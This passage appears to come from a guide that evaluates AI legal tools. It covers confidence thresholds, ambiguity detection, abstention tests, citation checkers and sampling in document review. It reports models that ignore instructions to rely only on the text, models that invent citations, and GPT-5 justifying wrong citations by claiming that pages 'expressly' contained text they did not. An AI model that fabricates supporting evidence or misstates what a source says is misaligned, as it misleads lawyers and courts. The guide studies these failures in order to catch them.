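Escalating the 60 answers with a disagreement would send a person 20% of the answers and 60% of the errors, three times as many errors as a random selection of 60 would be expected to contain. If the office had found 24 errors among the 240 unanimous answers and six among the other 60, both error rates would be 10% and the signal would be worthless. The 5% error rate for unanimous answers is based on 12 errors in 240, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The office should use the upper end when it decides whether these answers can skip review.

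The number of wrong answers in a test matters more than the total number of answers. A 100-question test of a tool with a 5% error rate produces about five errors, which is too few to compare signals. The office can add corrections from daily work, but these leave out wrong answers that nobody caught, which may be the ones the tool gave with the most confidence.

If the signal is a score, the office should use one part of the marked answers to choose the cut-off and the rest to measure the error rate. Demir used 30% of the answers for the first step and 70% for the second. As with conformal risk control, the result no longer holds when the model, the instructions or the type of document changes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds in a similar way and claims no guarantee once the data shift.

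For questions with a fixed list of answers, option probabilities and agreement between two different models are the best candidates for a review threshold, if they hold up when tested on the office's own work. If a platform hides probabilities, lawyers can run the same review table twice, with another model if the platform allows it, and send every difference to a person. Disagreement between repeated runs of one model is also a good reason for human review, but agreement is a poor reason to skip it. The office should not pass any answer because of a model's stated confidence percentage until it has shown that answers with high percentages have a low error rate.

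None of these legal tests covers a long research memo. They all scored a label, a choice from a list or a verdict. A memo may contain 18 claims, only one of them false, and a single confidence score for the whole text would not show the lawyer which claim to check.

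## Whether tools recognise ambiguous questions and ambiguous texts

The tests of confidence signals graded every answer against a key, which assumes that each question has one right answer. They therefore show little about whether a tool notices that a question lacks a detail or that a clause has two readings. Most research on this concerns questions rather than texts, and most of it uses general questions, not legal ones.

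### What search results reveal about a question

A tool that searches by meaning picks the passages whose lists of numbers are closest to the question's. Barillot and De Castro (2024), in *Topological quantification of ambiguity in semantic search*, also measure how those passages are arranged:

1. The software takes the passages closest to the question, at most 50.
2. It records the direction from the question to each passage.
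3. It links passages that lie in similar directions, then loosens the standard for "similar" until all of them form one group.
4. It notes the distance at which each separate group merged with another. The score is half the average of these distances, so a high score means that the results are fragmented.

The method is meant to distinguish underspecified questions from multi-topic ones. When a question is underspecified, the best response is to ask the user for more context. A multi-topic question is clear but covers several subjects, so the tool should fetch more passages. Barillot gives legal examples in an interview published by Carta, his employer. "Check compliance exposure" is underspecified if the user names no jurisdiction or regulation. An instruction about vetting a new client may be multi-topic, covering onboarding, sanctions and licensing.

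The researchers ran the test on 14 Nobel Prize lectures in physics, not on legal material, and cut the lectures into 919 short passages and 320 long ones. To simulate an underspecified question, they searched the long passages with a short one. To simulate a multi-topic question, they searched the short passages with a long one. With all four search models, the fragmentation score was about 0.2 higher for the multi-topic searches than for the underspecified ones, which mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.5.

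Scattered results therefore indicated a multi-topic question. Carta's article describes the results of both vague and multi-topic questions as more fragmented, but the experiment had no comparison group of clear, single-topic questions. A tool that asked for clarification whenever its results were scattered would mostly interrupt people whose questions were clear.

Passage length is also a poor proxy for ambiguity. A short passage had about 250 tokens, or nearly 200 words of connected text, and was far more specific than "What is the notice period?" Barillot and De Castro also required the top search result to overlap with the query, which excluded searches that had gone wrong. They do not report how often the score would classify a question correctly. In a law office, a search of 200 contracts based on one template might return a tight cluster of termination clauses for the notice-period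 question, even though the user meant the period for reporting defects.

### Testing the question itself

Another method ignores the search results and looks at how much the question changes when a model rewrites it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Volume*, had a model write 20 versions of each question and turned every version into a list of numbers, or vector, of length 1. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix V, the measure is essentially

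log det(VᵀV)

which grows as the versions spread apart. With only two versions, the determinant is 1 − s², where s is their similarity. It is 0.02 for a similarity of 0.99 and 0.51 for a similarity of 0.7. The software flags questions above a threshold, which the team chose using 100 labelled examples.

"Who played Spiderman?" should score high if the rewrites mention different films. But a model might rewrite the notice-period question as "How long is the notice period?" and "How much notice does the contract require?" These rewrites are similar to each other and just as ambiguous as the original, so the score would be low.

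The method correctly classified 58.0% of about 3,000 general questions. Half of the questions were ambiguous, so guessing would get 50%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.1%, compared with 66.7% for flagging every question as ambiguous. Asking ChatGPT directly whether each question was ambiguous gave 54.3% accuracy, or 57.3% when it reasoned step by step first.

Newer models do better, at least on general questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, asked ten open models to label questions as fully specified or underspecified. The best model correctly labelled 71% of 855 questions, and 77% of another 150 that a team member trained in linguistics had checked. It was the smallest of the four Qwen3 models tested, so larger models do not necessarily recognise ambiguity better.

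When the team ran this classifier on four standard benchmarks, it flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions. Some of those flags were probably needless. For example, one question asked who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because historical accounts of the father's death differ, but nothing is missing from the question itself.

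A classifier that is 77% accurate can still produce more needless flags than useful ones. Suppose 100 of an office's 1,000 questions are underspecified, and the classifier is right 77% of the time on both underspecified and clear questions. It flags 77 of the 100 underspecified questions, but also 207 of the 900 clear ones. Only 27% of its flags are justified, and it misses 23 underspecified questions.

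### Longer queries and clarifying questions

Users can avoid some of these problems by giving more context at the start. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well search software finds model clauses for contract drafting, using 114 queries written by lawyers. One query was "as-is clause", meaning a clause that makes the buyer accept goods in their present condition. Several models scored zero on it because all of their top five results were irrelevant. Yet the study's human annotators found as-is clauses easier to extract than some others on which the software got perfect scores. According to the paper, a simple keyword search would have found nearly all the as-is clauses.

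The query was therefore clear to people and difficult only for the software. A query that describes what the clause does, "IP infringement indemnity that covers trademark or copyright", got nearly perfect results. When the researchers expanded "as-is clause" and "change of control" into medium-length descriptions, the results improved significantly. Two queries are weak evidence for a general rule, but a longer description takes little effort to write. A user can write "clause in which the buyer accepts the goods as they are, without warranties" and run a keyword search as well.

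Software can also expand a vague question. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalMALR*, built a search system for Chinese statutes that rewrites the question from several legal angles, searches with each version and combines the results. They report large improvements over ordinary retrieval, including on 118 difficult questions, about half of which came from users of a commercial legal service. This method suits questions that raise several legal issues without naming them. It can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as the delivery date, so the tool still has to ask for it.

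Asking the user to clarify could improve answers substantially. Huang and colleagues had a model rewrite the underspecified questions so that each had only one meaning, and GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 37% to 57%. But the model that did the rewriting had seen the correct answers, so the gain is an upper limit on what clarification could achieve. The experiment did not test whether a model can work out what to ask.

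The user also has to be able to answer a clarifying question. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts for a mock online court. The lay people were less effective at reporting the legally relevant details. A tenant facing eviction may not know that the date the landlord served the notice matters. She can probably answer "When and how did you receive the notice?" but is less likely to be able to answer "Was service valid?"

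A user can request such questions in the prompt:

> Before you answer, check whether a missing fact or a second meaning of my question could change your answer. If so, ask me about it in plain language, explain briefly why it matters, and wait for my reply instead of assuming one.

Given the accuracy figures above, a model will probably miss some gaps and ask some needless questions. A lawyer can limit the interruptions by naming the details that usually matter in her field, such as the governing law, the relevant date and the client's role. The tool then only has to check whether each detail is given, which is probably easier than judging ambiguity in general.

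### Abstaining when a provision is missing

The most direct legal test of an "unclear" option uses South Korea's fire-safety rules, where a statute often leaves the details to a decree or technical standard. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions. One question asks which definition of "floor area" applies when checking whether a floor's openings exceed 1/30 of its area, where the first provision sets the 1/30 limit and the second defines floor area.

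The researchers gave each model both provisions, then only the first. In the second condition, they told the model to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient, and this was always the correct choice. The last column shows how often the models gave another answer.

| Model | Correct with both provisions | Abstained with one missing | Missed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 72.1% | 27.9% |
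| Qwen3-32B | 86.1% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Exaone-3.5 7.8B | 81.7% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 84.5% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model when given the full text, but it missed nearly half of the gaps. An office that tested it only on complete documents would not have found this weakness.

Some of the answers in the last column were probably right, since the models answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly with no documents, from training alone. But the answers in that column still broke the instruction to rely on the text. This matters in contract review because what a model learned about typical contracts may not hold for the one under review.

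The first column also gives an upper bound on the rate of needless flags. If every wrong answer with both provisions had been a needless "cannot be determined", the rate would be about 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Qwen3-8B. The real rates are probably lower, since some of those answers must have been ordinary mistakes.

A model that answers from search results will often be working with an incomplete set of rules, because searches commonly miss relevant provisions. For 876 questions that people had sent to the fire authorities, the better of two searches by meaning found only 54% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results. Also following the citations between provisions raised that figure to 55%, and raised the weaker search's figure from 49% to 53%.

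Further training on legal texts led two of the Qwen3 models to answer more questions correctly when they had both provisions, but to abstain less often when one was missing.

The design probably favoured the models, because the options included "cannot be determined" and the instructions pointed to it. A user who asks for a memo does not provide a list of options. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. It is now an old model, but newer ones may not be much better at abstaining. Lou and Shin cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study of general questions, which found that larger models abstained hardly any better and that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Their own experiment with legal exam questions counted only correct answers, so it does not show how often a model recognised that it should not answer.

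This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results, since their best classifier was a reasoning model. The difference may be due to the task, because their models only had to judge the question, while a model that has to produce an answer may fill a gap in order to finish. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases fit this explanation, since asking a model to check worked better than asking it to solve. It would be sensible to ask first whether the documents settle the question, and to request the answer in a separate step.

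### Unsettled law and clauses with two readings

A careful reader can identify a missing provision, but when the law is unsettled, lawyers may disagree even with all the relevant sources available. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 questions come close to this situation, because the judges had split on every one. A perfect detector of unsettled law would flag all 500.

An office that flagged a question whenever a model changed its answer across 20 runs would have missed 89% of the split cases with Claude 3.5, 57% with GPT-4o and 50% with Gemini 1.5. Running two different models once each and flagging any disagreement would have missed 70% to 79%, depending on the pair. The researchers had told the models to pick a winner, so these figures do not show what an "unclear" option would have achieved. The set also contained no easy questions, so the rate of needless flags is unknown.

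Common contract benchmarks provide even less evidence about ambiguity, because their designers try to remove it. In Wang and colleagues' clause searches, the people rating the results disagreed substantially in 21% of cases. A panel of three to six attorneys reviewed these cases and brought the scores closer together, and the final score was an average. This suits a search benchmark but hides the disagreements that a test of ambiguity would need. Baratov and colleagues' contract questions had no label for a clause with two readings, so a model could get every question right without ever flagging an ambiguous clause.

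A clause might be ambiguous if small changes in wording make the model switch its answer. The available legal evidence is indirect. Lou and Shin put typing errors into 100 exam questions, in up to one of every two words, and found that accuracy generally fell and the ranking of their three models changed. But accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, for example if five go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Typing errors also make a question harder to read, so a changed answer does not show that the underlying text is ambiguous.

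A more useful variation is to ask the question in reverse. In the earlier review of confidentiality agreements, clause 3 allowed disclosure to "employees and advisers who have signed an undertaking". A reviewer could put "Must employees sign an undertaking before they see the information?" in one column and "May employees see the information without signing an undertaking?" in another. Two "Yes" answers contradict each other, so the clause should go to a person. If the model reads the clause the same way both times, the answers will be consistent and the ambiguity will go undetected.

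An "unclear" rule has to cover several situations, and the evidence for each is different:

| Situation | Closest test | Material |
|---|---|---|
| A provision is missing | Chae and colleagues: models missed 28% to 57% of the gaps | Korean statutes |
| Facts contradict each other | Sadowski and Chudziak: a separate checking request can help | Tax cases |
| The law is unsettled | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme: repeated runs missed 50% to 89% of split cases | US appeals, with no "unclear" option |
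| The question is underspecified | Huang and colleagues: the best classifier got 23% to 29% wrong | General questions |
| A fact is missing | *AbstentionBench*: training in reasoning reduced abstention | General questions |
| A clause has two readings | None of these tests | None |

An office can fill in the last row for its own contracts by testing paired clauses. It collects 30 clauses whose meaning its lawyers or their clients have disputed. Two lawyers separately write down the readings they see, and the office keeps only the clauses for which both list the same two readings. One of the lawyers then rewrites each of these clauses to have only one reading. Clause 3, for example, could become "to any employee, and to any adviser who has signed an undertaking".

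The office mixes the originals with the rewritten versions and runs the tool on all of them with its usual instructions. The share of originals that come back as "Yes" or "No" is the rate of missed ambiguity, and the share of rewritten clauses marked "Unclear" is the rate of needless flags. The office needs both figures, because a tool that marked everything "Unclear" would miss no ambiguity but would flag every clear clause. A lawyer should also compare the readings in the output with the ones her colleagues wrote down. A flag based on a far-fetched reading still gets the clause to a person, but it may distract that person from the real problem.

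If the tool misses many of the originals, the office can change the instructions so that the model gives the best argument for each answer before it picks a label. This will probably also increase needless flags, so the office should measure the rates of misses and needless flags again on new pairs. Thirty originals are enough to reveal a serious weakness, but even if the tool flags all of them, it could still miss up to about 10% of such clauses. The miss rate may be higher in daily work, because the test includes only ambiguities that somebody had already noticed.

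## Automated checks on citations, quotations and sources

Software can look up whether a cited case exists, whereas deciding whether a clause has two readings takes judgement. This check is still necessary with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. They looked up the roughly 8,000 citations it produced in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

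Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a filing with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. No comparable figure seems to exist for the models OpenAI has released since.

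### What a checker does

A typical US citation is "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". A thorough checker handles it in six steps:

1. It extracts the citation from the brief, along with any quotation and the claim that the citation supports. If it overlooks a citation, none of the later steps will check it.
2. It looks up the reference. The database should return a decision that starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series.
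3. It compares the names. This takes some tolerance, because a brief may write "FOP Lodge No. 89" for "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89".
4. It searches the decision for the quoted words and checks that they appear on page 767.
5. It compares the claim with the holding, usually by asking a language model whether the decision supports it.
6. It consults a citator, such as Shepard's, to see whether the decision is still good law.

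Some products cover only part of this list. According to LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), LawDroid's checker extracts the citations, compares them with CourtListener and applies an 80% match threshold. Raising the threshold would flag more harmless abbreviations, but lowering it would let more wrong names through.

The holding is harder to check because a decision can contain the words a brief relies on without ruling as the brief claims. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a brief that claimed an appeals court had ruled against "100% healed" policies, which keep employees away from work until they have fully recovered. A text search would have accepted the citation because the phrase was in the decision, but it appeared there only in the plaintiff's own request to return to work.

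Citators are also less reliable than many lawyers assume. Legal Tech Monitor cites a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 pairs of decisions. In each pair, at least one of three citators reported that the later decision had treated the earlier one negatively. All three agreed on only 53 pairs. Shepard's missed or mislabeled the treatment in 33% of the pairs, Westlaw's KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. *Is it a “Good” Case?* (Niedringhaus, 2019) quotes Hellyer's conclusion that the result depends mainly on which citator a lawyer uses. The services may have improved since 2018, but a lawyer with access to two should run both on the cases her argument depends on.

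### Catching planted errors

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts to test checkers. A thousand were excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed before 2022, and the team planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements of a case's holding written by language models, and only 42 of these statements were correct. The results come from 390 of the 1,300 texts.

The team ran GPT-5 in custom software that let it search CourtListener and the web, read decisions and keep a record of what it had verified. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made agent, with the model Opus 4.8 and similar search tools.

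| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall by kind of error: | | |
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Claude Code had the higher F1 score, but F1 weights recall and precision equally. Recall matters more for a court filing, because a missed error usually costs far more than a needless check. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would catch about 22 more than Claude Code but raise about 124 more flags, or roughly six extra flags per extra error. If each flag takes ten minutes to check at $300 an hour, each additional error found would cost about $300, and an invented case in a filing can easily cost more.

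GPT-5 needed its search tools to reach this recall. Without them, it found only 58.2% of the errors.

The perfect scores for non-existent cases are less impressive than they look because the team made up these citations using series of law reports that do not exist. A citation that an AI tool invents in actual use is more likely to name a genuine series. It may then lead to an unrelated case, which the checker has to recognise as a mismatch. GPT-5 also caught all the mismatches, but some weaker models did not. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model tested, missed about half.

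The software also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, years before ChatGPT was available. One brief cited "Fuentes v. Shervin" instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*, and another gave volume 216 instead of 276. An office can therefore benefit from running a checker on briefs written entirely by people.

### Missing databases and step limits

About 10% of the citations in the briefs that the team collected were missing from CourtListener. Most of these had Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which the free database often can't match to a case. A weak checker assumes that a missing citation is fabricated. Among genuine citations that a direct lookup missed, GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% and Claude Code 11%. Claude Code often searched for the decision by its content, which finds the case but does not confirm that the Westlaw number in the brief belongs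 to it.

Page numbers were a bigger problem. About a fifth of the decisions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so it was often impossible to confirm that a cited page was wrong. A checker connected to Westlaw or Lexis should do better, although the study did not test one.

GPT-5 also missed some errors because the software limited it to 30 steps per text (a step could be one search or reading one passage). It reached the limit on 29.5% of the texts. Of the missed errors the team analysed, 37% occurred because GPT-5 ran out of steps before verifying the citation. Another 31% resulted from failures such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. GPT-5 wasted many steps, repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of the texts.

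Half of these texts had no more than two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000. Users should therefore give a general agent a long brief in short sections and ask for a result for every citation. A missing result shows that the check is incomplete. If the agent lists only problems, users cannot tell a citation it verified from one it never reached.

### Checking a claim when the page is available

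*Is this Citation on Point?*, published in August, avoids the database problem by giving the model the text of the cited page. It covers some models newer than GPT-5, but not those at the top of the October leaderboard. The test errors were created by replacing either the whole case or only the page number in genuine citations. All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case, but they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

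The paper then tested a stricter prompt that told the model to check that quoted words appear on the page and to reject a page that discusses the same topic without supporting the claim. The table shows the results for court opinions before and after this change.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 78% | 35% → 49% |
| GPT-5 | 56% → 69% | 12% → 17% |
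| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 68% | 11% → 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% |

With the stricter prompt, every model flagged more of the sound citations as well as more of the wrong ones. The change was worthwhile for Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while its false flags rose by one point. GPT-4o's false flags rose much more, to half of the sound citations.

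A wrong page number is a minor error, but the test measures whether a model can distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that merely concerns the same dispute, which it must do to detect misstated holdings. The models' true performance may be somewhat better than these figures, because a few of the changed pages probably still supported the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the answer key 84% to 88% of the time.

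The paper also examined the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted. In one example, a brief quoted a decision as requiring that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the substituted page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that is not on the page. In about two-thirds of these errors, it claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained text that was not there. A reviewer who reads only the checker's explanation could easily be convinced that the page supports the citation.

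In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to notice that a quotation was cited to the wrong page, the quoted words did not appear on that page. An ordinary text search would have caught most of these errors. Offices should therefore check quotations with an exact text search that allows for brackets and ellipses, and reserve the language model for questions of meaning.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

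Contract summaries and chatbot answers often have no formal citations, but software can still compare them with the documents they rely on. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, turn the source, the question and the answer into networks of people, organisations, dates and provisions, linked by relations such as "shall pay". They then calculate

fidelity = α × (share of names and other items in the answer that also appear in the source or question) + (1 − α) × (share of relations in the answer that they support)

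where α is usually about 0.7.

For example, suppose a lease requires the tenant to pay the landlord $5,000 by 1 March, but the answer says the landlord must pay the tenant. The parties, amount and date all appear in the lease, so the first share is 1. If the software extracts two relations and only the one about the date is right, the second share is 0.5. The total is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85, a high score for an answer that reverses the obligation. An office should therefore check the relations score separately. The software also lists the unsupported items and relations, so a reviewer knows where to look.

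Noël and colleagues tested HalluGraph on 550 question-and-answer pairs about leases and 550 about appellate decisions. They created the wrong answers by swapping names or adding contradictions. HalluGraph scored a right answer higher than a wrong one in about 94% of comparisons for leases and 84% for decisions. These figures don't show what share of errors an office would catch, which depends on where it sets the score threshold. An existing method that tests whether one text follows from another reached 92% for leases and 69% for decisions, so HalluGraph's advantage was small for leases and larger for decisions.

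Scores based on similarity of meaning did little better than chance, at 60% and 54%, because "Plaintiff" and "Defendant" are close in meaning even though swapping them can reverse a ruling. Buyers should therefore ask vendors that rely on such scores how well their tools detect swapped parties. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025), the litigation platform Clearbrief uses low "semantic scores" to flag sources that may not support a claim, though its method may differ from the one in the study.

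HalluGraph may also detect planted name swaps more easily than real errors. Its performance fell to about 85% on leases with convoluted clauses, because the software failed to extract some of the names. It did worse than chance on a benchmark of short general texts, which gave it too few items to compare. It also can't detect omissions, because both shares count only what is in the answer, so a summary that leaves out the one exception to a rule can score a perfect 1.

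*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for a chatbot that advises consumers in India. The checker retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, summarises the conversation so far and asks a language model to list unsupported statements. The model then rates each statement's severity from 1 to 5, and the software drops any rated below 4. In one chat, this filter removed a flag on a polite offer of further help but kept flags on a court's address and telephone numbers.

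In a test on 115 chats, HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini caught 94.3% of the errors (its recall), and 54.3% of its flags were correct (its precision). With Llama 3.1, recall was 80.6% and precision was about the same. Two existing detectors had higher recall than either version, but only about 30% of their flags were correct. HalluDetect's true recall may be lower, because the people who prepared the answer key used HalluDetect to find errors, so any error that both they and the software missed would not count against it.

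The checker passed a plausible but false street address for an airline's office and wrongly flagged an email address the user had typed in earlier. Passing the false address is the more worrying mistake, since a consumer might send a complaint there and miss a deadline.

### Commercial checkers

No independent test of a commercial citation checker seems to be public. Black, in *Fighting Hallucinations*, lists seven products and what each one checks, but gives no error rates, and she works for a legal software company. Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026) shows one of the seven, BriefCatch RealityCheck, checking a filing with invented quotations and misstated holdings. The vendor chose the filing after a court had identified its errors.

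Filevine, which sells legal case management software, has done the largest test with published figures. Legal Tech Monitor saw the company's unpublished paper. Filevine ran its checker on the lawyers' briefs from 68 federal matters in which a judge had identified citations that AI may have invented. The tool verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged 38.2%, including 8.4% as severe. According to the paper, the tool caught the defects the courts had already found.

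The results do not include the share of flags that were justified. Each brief had about 12 flags on average, some for sources that the tool could not open. Every brief in the test was known to be faulty, so the results also do not show how many needless flags a sound brief would produce.

Filevine's labels help a firm decide which citations a person should review. They include "verified", "unverified", "suspect", "ambiguous" and "mischaracterized". A firm can send every citation not labeled "verified" to a lawyer, but should keep the "unverified" ones separate, because someone with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can clear many of them in a minute.

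The product also has a citator that checks a passage the user selects. It can find decisions that contradict the passage even if they never cite the case it comes from. But Filevine's product manager confirmed that a lawyer who checks one passage might not learn that a higher court reversed the case on another point. The lawyer should therefore also run an ordinary citator on the whole decision.

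An office can test a checker before buying it by planting errors in old briefs with verified citations. Ten errors of each kind will expose a serious weakness, and the flags on the unaltered citations show how much needless work to expect. If the tool catches all ten misstated holdings, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such errors in real use.

People representing themselves can use free tools. Black mentions CaseRead, which screens pasted text for invented cases, and LawDroid's checker, which is free for up to five documents. In Canada, the free database CanLII has nearly every decision since 2001, so failing to find a recent case there is strong evidence that it is invented. In the United States, a failed search is only a reason to keep looking.

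### A brief with 200 citations

Suppose a brief has 200 citations, 10 of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false citations and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Only eight of the 27 flags are correct, a precision of 30%. If 50 of the 200 citations were false, the same checker would raise 40 correct flags and 15 false ones, a precision of 73%. About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' benchmark contained an error, so those checkers would probably be less precise on a carefully prepared brief.

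The 173 unflagged citations still need reading. Only about 1% are false, but one false citation can embarrass the lawyer in court. If the checker has an 80% chance of catching each error independently, it will find all ten in only 11% of such briefs. The errors it misses are also likely to be subtle, such as a real case with a misstated holding.

At ten minutes per citation, reading the 27 flagged citations takes four and a half hours, and reading the rest takes another 29 hours. At $300 an hour, finding each of the last two errors costs about $4,300. That is expensive, but a careful lawyer does much of this reading anyway to decide whether to rely on a case. She can use the checker's results to set the reading order, starting with the flagged citations and then the cases that her main arguments depend on.

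### Using one model to check another

Some offices use a second model to review the first one's work, and courts have seen cases in which lawyers used AI to check AI output. If a second checker had the same error rates as the one in the example and its mistakes were independent of the first's, running both would leave an average of 0.4 false citations in the brief instead of two, but would raise the number of false flags from 19 to about 36. If the second checker caught only a quarter of the errors that the first one missed, an average of 1.5 false citations would remain.

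No study seems to have measured how often a drafting model and a checking model share a citation error, but the overlap in their training text makes some shared errors likely. The drafting model may also pick a wrong case because it discusses the right doctrine, and the checking model may accept it for the same reason. In Demir's test, described earlier, six models chose the same wrong case for one passage.

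Asking a model to correct a draft can reduce errors without eliminating them. When Anaokar and colleagues added an editing step to their chatbot, errors fell from 0.77 to 0.45 per response. But the share of chats with at least one error fell only from 63% to 57% (from 19 to 17 of 30 simulated chats). They counted errors using HalluDetect, so these figures leave out any it missed.

A second model is more useful if it has to produce evidence that ordinary software can verify. A lawyer can give it the claim and the text of the decision, without the first model's explanation, and use a prompt such as this:

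> Copy, word for word, the sentences in this decision that support the claim, and give their page numbers. State whether they come from the court's own reasoning, the court's account of a party's argument, or a dissent. If the decision discusses the subject but does not support the claim, write "not supported". Use only the text provided.

She then searches the decision for the copied sentences. If they are missing, the model invented its evidence, as GPT-5 did with the casino page. Otherwise, she still has to decide whether they support the claim, reading those few lines first and then the surrounding pages. If the sentences support two readings of the holding, another model's answer does not settle which is right, and the citation should go to a lawyer who knows the case.

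## Score cut-offs and sampling in litigation document review

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have hundreds of thousands of emails to search. For more than a decade, lawyers have used software scores to decide which ones people should read. No other legal task has such a long record of setting and testing thresholds.

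In technology-assisted review (TAR), software scores each document for relevance, and people read the ones above a cut-off. A low score removes a document from the review, whereas the thresholds described earlier send low-scoring answers to a person. Lawyers therefore read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. This works because the set of documents is fixed.

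### Estimating what the review missed

Suppose a company has 100,000 emails.

1. Reviewers mark some emails as relevant or not, and the software learns from their decisions. In one version, continuous active learning, it retrains as they work and puts the emails most likely to be relevant next in the queue.
2. The team stops when the next emails in the queue are rarely relevant. By then it has read 20,000 emails and found 9,200 relevant ones.
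3. The team draws a random sample of 1,500 from the 80,000 discarded emails and reads them. Fifteen are relevant, or 1%. Lawyers call this share the elusion rate.
4. If 1% of all the discarded emails are relevant, the team missed about 800.

recall = 9,200 / (9,200 + 800) = 92%

Another sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 or 20 relevant emails. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, which means roughly 450 to 1,300 missed emails and recall of 87% to 95%. A team that has promised recall of at least 90% can't be confident that it has achieved it. A sample of 6,000 would roughly halve the width of the interval.

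The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the people reading the sample overlook a third of the relevant emails in it, the true number is about 23 and recall is about 88%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, notes that bias may cause such mistakes if reviewers know that every document in front of them has already failed the first review. Mixing in some documents from above the cut-off, without labels, should reduce this bias.

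A low elusion rate can also hide poor recall when relevant documents are rare. If the team had found only 1,000 relevant emails and missed the same 800, the elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 56%.

### From early research to court approval

In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack published a paper arguing that TAR could be more effective and more efficient than having people read everything. It used results from a 2009 research competition on a collection of 569,034 emails, of which typically 0.6% were relevant to a given topic. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the results ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision.

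A year later, Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first court opinion approving TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, describes the conditions as a reasonable process with quality control, at a cost proportionate to the case. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, his later opinions in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* and *Hyles v. City of New York* made TAR routine and let the party producing the documents choose the method.

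Lawyers then began to argue about how to test a search. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the law firm Sidley reports, the parties disagreed on whether to measure recall or elusion and on how precise the sample should be. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, which takes about 3,400 documents, and the defendants wanted 95% confidence with a margin of five points, which takes about 385.

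Courts have also used sampling to check lawyers' own relevance decisions. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a 2025 order that let Uber inspect samples of plaintiffs' social media activity and see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had marked as relevant.

### Borderline scores in language-model review

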